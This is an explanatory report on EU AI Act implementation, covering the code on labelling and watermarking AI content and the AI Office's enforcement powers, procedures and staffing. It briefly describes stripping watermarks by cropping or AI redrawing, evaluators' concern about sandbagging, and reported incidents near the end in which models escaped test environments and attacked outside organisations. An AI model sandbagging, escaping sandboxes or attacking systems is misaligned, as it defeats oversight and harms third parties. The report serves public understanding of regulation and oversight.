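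The network removes the metadata when the picture is uploaded. The draft encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve marks but doesn't require them to. A private user then takes a screenshot, crops out the label and reposts the picture as news of a flood. This user isn't a deployer under the Act and has no duty to label anything.

After the screenshot and the cropping, only the two watermarks are left, provided they work as the draft requires. A journalist who doubts the picture can read the public watermark, find the generator's detection tool and upload the picture to it. The tool finds the more secure watermark and reports that the picture is AI-generated.

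Someone more determined could run the picture through another AI model that redraws it without the watermarks. The draft requires providers to test for such attacks, but to resist them only as far as technically feasible. If the attack succeeds, the journalist depends on optional measures. The provider may have kept a fingerprint that still matches the picture, or may offer forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation without relying on a mark.

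The tool can show that a picture is artificial if the picture is marked. If it finds no mark, the journalist still can't tell whether the picture is a photograph or came from a generator whose provider never marked its output.

### Labels, and what changed from the first draft

The second draft lets deployers who sign the code develop their own icons, labels and disclaimers, provided these meet minimum rules for design and placement. It also proposes a free EU icon, with rough examples in an annex. The drafters wanted a task force to develop an interactive version later, which would show people who open it exactly what the AI had changed. More flexible rules apply to artistic, satirical and fictional works.

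The first draft distinguished between AI-generated and AI-assisted content. The second draft dropped this distinction, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). This makes labelling easier for small publishers, which no longer have to decide which category their content belongs in. But the label now gives readers less information, because it can stand for either an invented scene or a photograph with one person removed. The interactive icon would restore some of that information.

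The provider rules also became lighter. The drafters merged or removed several measures, and measures that went beyond the Act's requirements became voluntary. They left disputes about definitions and exceptions to separate Commission guidelines on Article 50.

Hundreds of participants from industry, universities and civil society had commented on the first draft, as had member states and members of the European Parliament. The chairs' introduction mentions "conflicting views and interests" without naming who held them. Judging by the changes, objections about cost, complexity and legal overreach had the most influence.

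### The final code and its signatories

The European Commission published the final code on 10 June, according to its *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). Companies then had less than eight weeks before Article 50 began to apply, and the accompanying guidelines did not come out until 20 July. Providers of older generators got an extension, but deployers did not.

The Commission and the AI Board assessed the code as adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply. Other companies must show that their own methods are good enough, and may have to convince several national authorities separately. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, the amended Act would have allowed it to set binding common rules. A company can sign the provider section, the deployer section or both, but can't choose individual commitments from a section.

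About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission's (2026) list had 266, with 103 signatures for the provider section and 219 for the deployer section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed as providers. The number of signatures overstates how many generators the code covers, because companies that sell marking tools can also sign the provider section. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. Neither Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, nor the company behind Grok was on the list, but Article 50 still applies to both.

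## Preparing to supervise general-purpose AI models

In the first quarter of 2026, the AI Office was drafting the procedure for using the powers that the European Commission would gain on 2 August over providers of general-purpose AI models. Until then, the Office relied on the providers' cooperation.

### The powers in order of use

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the provider must keep and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state a purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent, and again before using either of the next two powers.

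If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate that risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and demand access to the model, including its source code.

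Next come orders to change something, although the Act calls them requests. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds, with different conditions:

- The Commission can tell any provider to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright.
- It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A worrying answer to an information request is not enough.
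- It can restrict a model's release, withdraw the model or recall it. Article 93 requires only that this be "necessary and appropriate".

The harshest measure has the loosest wording, but a court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why a milder one would not have worked. A recall would also do little once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

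A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and take no further action.

The maximum fine for GPAI providers is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access and ignoring an order. Christoph instead gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or access, while Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions fines of up to 7%, which is the maximum for prohibited practices.

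The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The €15 million limit applies to every provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must keep the fine proportionate and take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

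### Talks with providers and a list of priorities

On 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce for the GPAI code, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The office chairs it, and any company that has signed the code can join. Members discuss how to apply the code, comment on draft guidance and exchange views on new technology. The taskforce must meet at least once a year. The office promised to register the meetings and publish short summaries without commercial secrets.

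The taskforce lets a small regulator learn with little effort how companies interpret their commitments. It also gives those companies a forum, which outsiders lack, for influencing guidance, although the office still has to hold its public consultations. Meta could not join because it had not signed the code. The company behind Grok had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Most of the contact with individual providers was also informal. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office informally asked companies how they complied with copyright rules, but several never replied.

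Also in February, the Commission decided which of the Act's many detailed rules to write first. The list comes from an internal note that the news service MLex saw. Simmons & Simmons summarise it as follows:

| To advance | To defer |
|---|---|
| Procedure for enforcing the GPAI rules (second quarter of 2026) | Qualitative criteria for naming models with systemic risk |
| Rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision (first quarter) | Methods for measuring the energy used in training |
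| The AI Office's supervision of AI systems (third quarter) | Updates to the documentation that GPAI providers must keep |
| Review of the computing threshold for systemic risk (tentatively 2026) | Formal acts approving GPAI codes of practice |
| Conditions for testing AI in real-world settings (late 2026 or early 2027) | Template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale |
| | Pay for the scientific panel |

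It was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out the deferred items for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The Act places the heaviest duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. As training runs grow, more models cross this threshold, including some that are no longer among the most capable. Raising it would release those models from the extra duties. But a smaller model can also be dangerous, for instance because it is unusually good at hacking, and the qualitative criteria would help the Commission identify such a model. Deferring those criteria while reviewing the threshold means relying for longer on the amount of computation used in training rather than on a measure of capability.

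Deferring the panel's pay is also awkward, because the Commission may need its members to carry out evaluations.

### The draft procedure and its critics

The first task was to set out the enforcement procedure. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was already preparing it in December 2025, as a single act covering evaluations, confidentiality and sanctions. The Commission published a draft implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April.

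Two of the responses show the main disagreement. CCIA Europe, which represents the technology industry, asks for narrower powers and stronger rights of defence in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, mostly supports the draft and wants it to go further (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The European Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July.

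The draft listed the kinds of access to a model that the Commission could demand. The most limited was an application programming interface (API), through which software sends the model prompts and receives its answers, as a paying customer's software does. The Commission could also demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators could inspect and change the state of the system while it was running. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, the draft also included every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

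Evaluators who only have access to a model through an API can miss a great deal. Uuk cites a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR warned that its set-up could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Evaluators who have the weights can run the model on their own machines and study its internal workings, but each extra copy of the weights could also be stolen.

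CCIA Europe called the access unlimited and wanted access beyond an API to be a last resort. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which providers can cite against excessive demands. The Commission made no other concessions. The list is explicitly open-ended, and providers may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. Uuk also wanted a clear right to test versions of a model without its safeguards. The regulation does not mention such versions, but employee-level access should cover them if the provider's staff use them.

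Providers normally log who uses a model and what they do with it. The draft allowed the Commission to make providers "disable and remove" logging of the Commission's access. Uuk supported this because a provider that saw the tests could adapt the model to pass them. CCIA Europe objected that logs help providers detect intruders, and that the AI Act requires good cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. It suggested testing in a controlled environment where logging would continue.

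Both concerns are reasonable. The final text drops "and remove" but keeps the power to have logging disabled to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This allows a controlled environment if the Commission is willing to use one.

**Independent experts.** Under the draft, the Commission would check whether an expert had worked under contract for the provider in the previous 12 months. Uuk pointed out that this check would miss research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, looks at industry employment over three years. But Uuk proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others know how to do the work.

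The final regulation requires a declaration of interests and extends the check to cover at least the previous 12 months and contracts with any other provider. The Commission still only has to take such ties into account, so an expert who worked for OpenAI six months earlier could, in principle, evaluate one of its models. The regulation does not include Uuk's proposal to ban experts from joining a GPAI provider for 12 months afterwards.

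CCIA Europe won providers a partial right to object to an expert's appointment. They can submit "reasoned observations", but these can end an appointment only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not qualify. The association also argued that members of the scientific panel should not carry out evaluations, because the Act did not give them that task. This argument is weak, since Article 92 specifically allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel.

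The most controversial provision lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, it can act on the basis of an apparent infringement and can keep a model off the market.

CCIA Europe argued that the power to issue urgent orders based on a first impression went beyond the AI Act and gave providers no right to be heard first. The objection is serious because an implementing act cannot add powers to the law it implements. Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model, which suggests that the legislators accepted the basic idea, but it doesn't mention urgent orders of this kind. The first provider to receive one would probably challenge it in court. Uuk wanted the power to continue after proceedings open and to explicitly cover models already on sale, but the Commission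 made neither change.

**The right to reply.** Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The draft implementing regulation gave providers at least 14 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The industry association CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The final regulation gives providers at least 21 days and lets them request an extension. It keeps the page limit but does not count annexes that contain only evidence.

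**Access to the file.** Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can see the evidence against it. The file may contain other companies' secrets, such as documents from a customer that complained, so the provider receives the documents that the findings mention with confidential parts blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the full documents, and they may not share them with the provider.

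CCIA Europe still considered the protection of secrets too weak. Uuk was more worried about customers who build products on another company's model. They could lose access to it after complaining, so Uuk wanted complainants' identities to be confidential by default. The final regulation protects confidential information in general but contains no such rule. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish evaluation results, which Uuk had requested so that the public could judge how well the supervision works.

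**Time limits.** The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the infringement ends. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. For example, if a provider publishes no summary of its training data until March 2027, the Commission can fine it until March 2032. If the Commission sends an information request about the case in January 2030, the deadline moves to January 2035. The final deadline is March 2037, unless court proceedings have suspended the period. CCIA Europe wanted investigative steps to suspend the period rather than restart it, but the Commission kept its version.

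The one remaining gap is that Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which add up until a company complies, but does not state when the Commission can impose them or how high they can be. Uuk asked the Commission to settle this in the regulation, but it did not. Probably only the legislators can fix it, for the same reason that the interim measures are vulnerable.

The Commission had planned to adopt the regulation by the end of June but was three weeks late. As a result, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. During those eight days, the Commission could still send information requests, which do not depend on the regulation, but an urgent order against a model would have lacked its procedural basis.

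### Staff for the job

The AI Office had more than 125 people around September 2025, according to Transformer, a news site about AI. It planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought it to about 160. In July 2026 it had 145, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

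Only some of the AI Office's staff supervise models. The official counted 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier put the safety unit at over 40 out of more than 140 staff, in a parliamentary reply quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

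As late as autumn 2025, the office also had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The office has since appointed an adviser, according to Mätzler.

Transformer describes several obstacles to hiring. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while AI companies can pay technical staff millions. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, had about 250 staff in August 2025. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

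The office's compliance and safety units had 72 staff between them in July 2026, far fewer than outside estimates of what the office needs. Axel Voss, a German MEP, called for at least 200 in those two units alone. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 for GPAI supervision by 2030, according to Christoph.

The Commission gives a more favourable account. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". Even if all 38 went to the two teams, the total would be 110. The office must also supervise some AI systems under the amended Act, a task the Commission had estimated would require 53 posts.

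The numbers matter less if the office concentrates on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should focus on the small number of providers with the most capable models. That seems the only realistic option for now, but it would leave the office little time for the dozens of other providers that also have duties under the Act.

### What the Commission has done since August

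The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The recipients included companies that had published no training-data summary or had ignored the earlier informal questions. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

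In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

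In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

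Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's case would be strongest if the model was already on the market when it was tested. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to argue that the provider's duties for its existing models extend to what happens in its laboratory.

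On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could lead to a fine without an evaluation of the models, but the Commission would have to evaluate a model before ordering either company to reduce a systemic risk.
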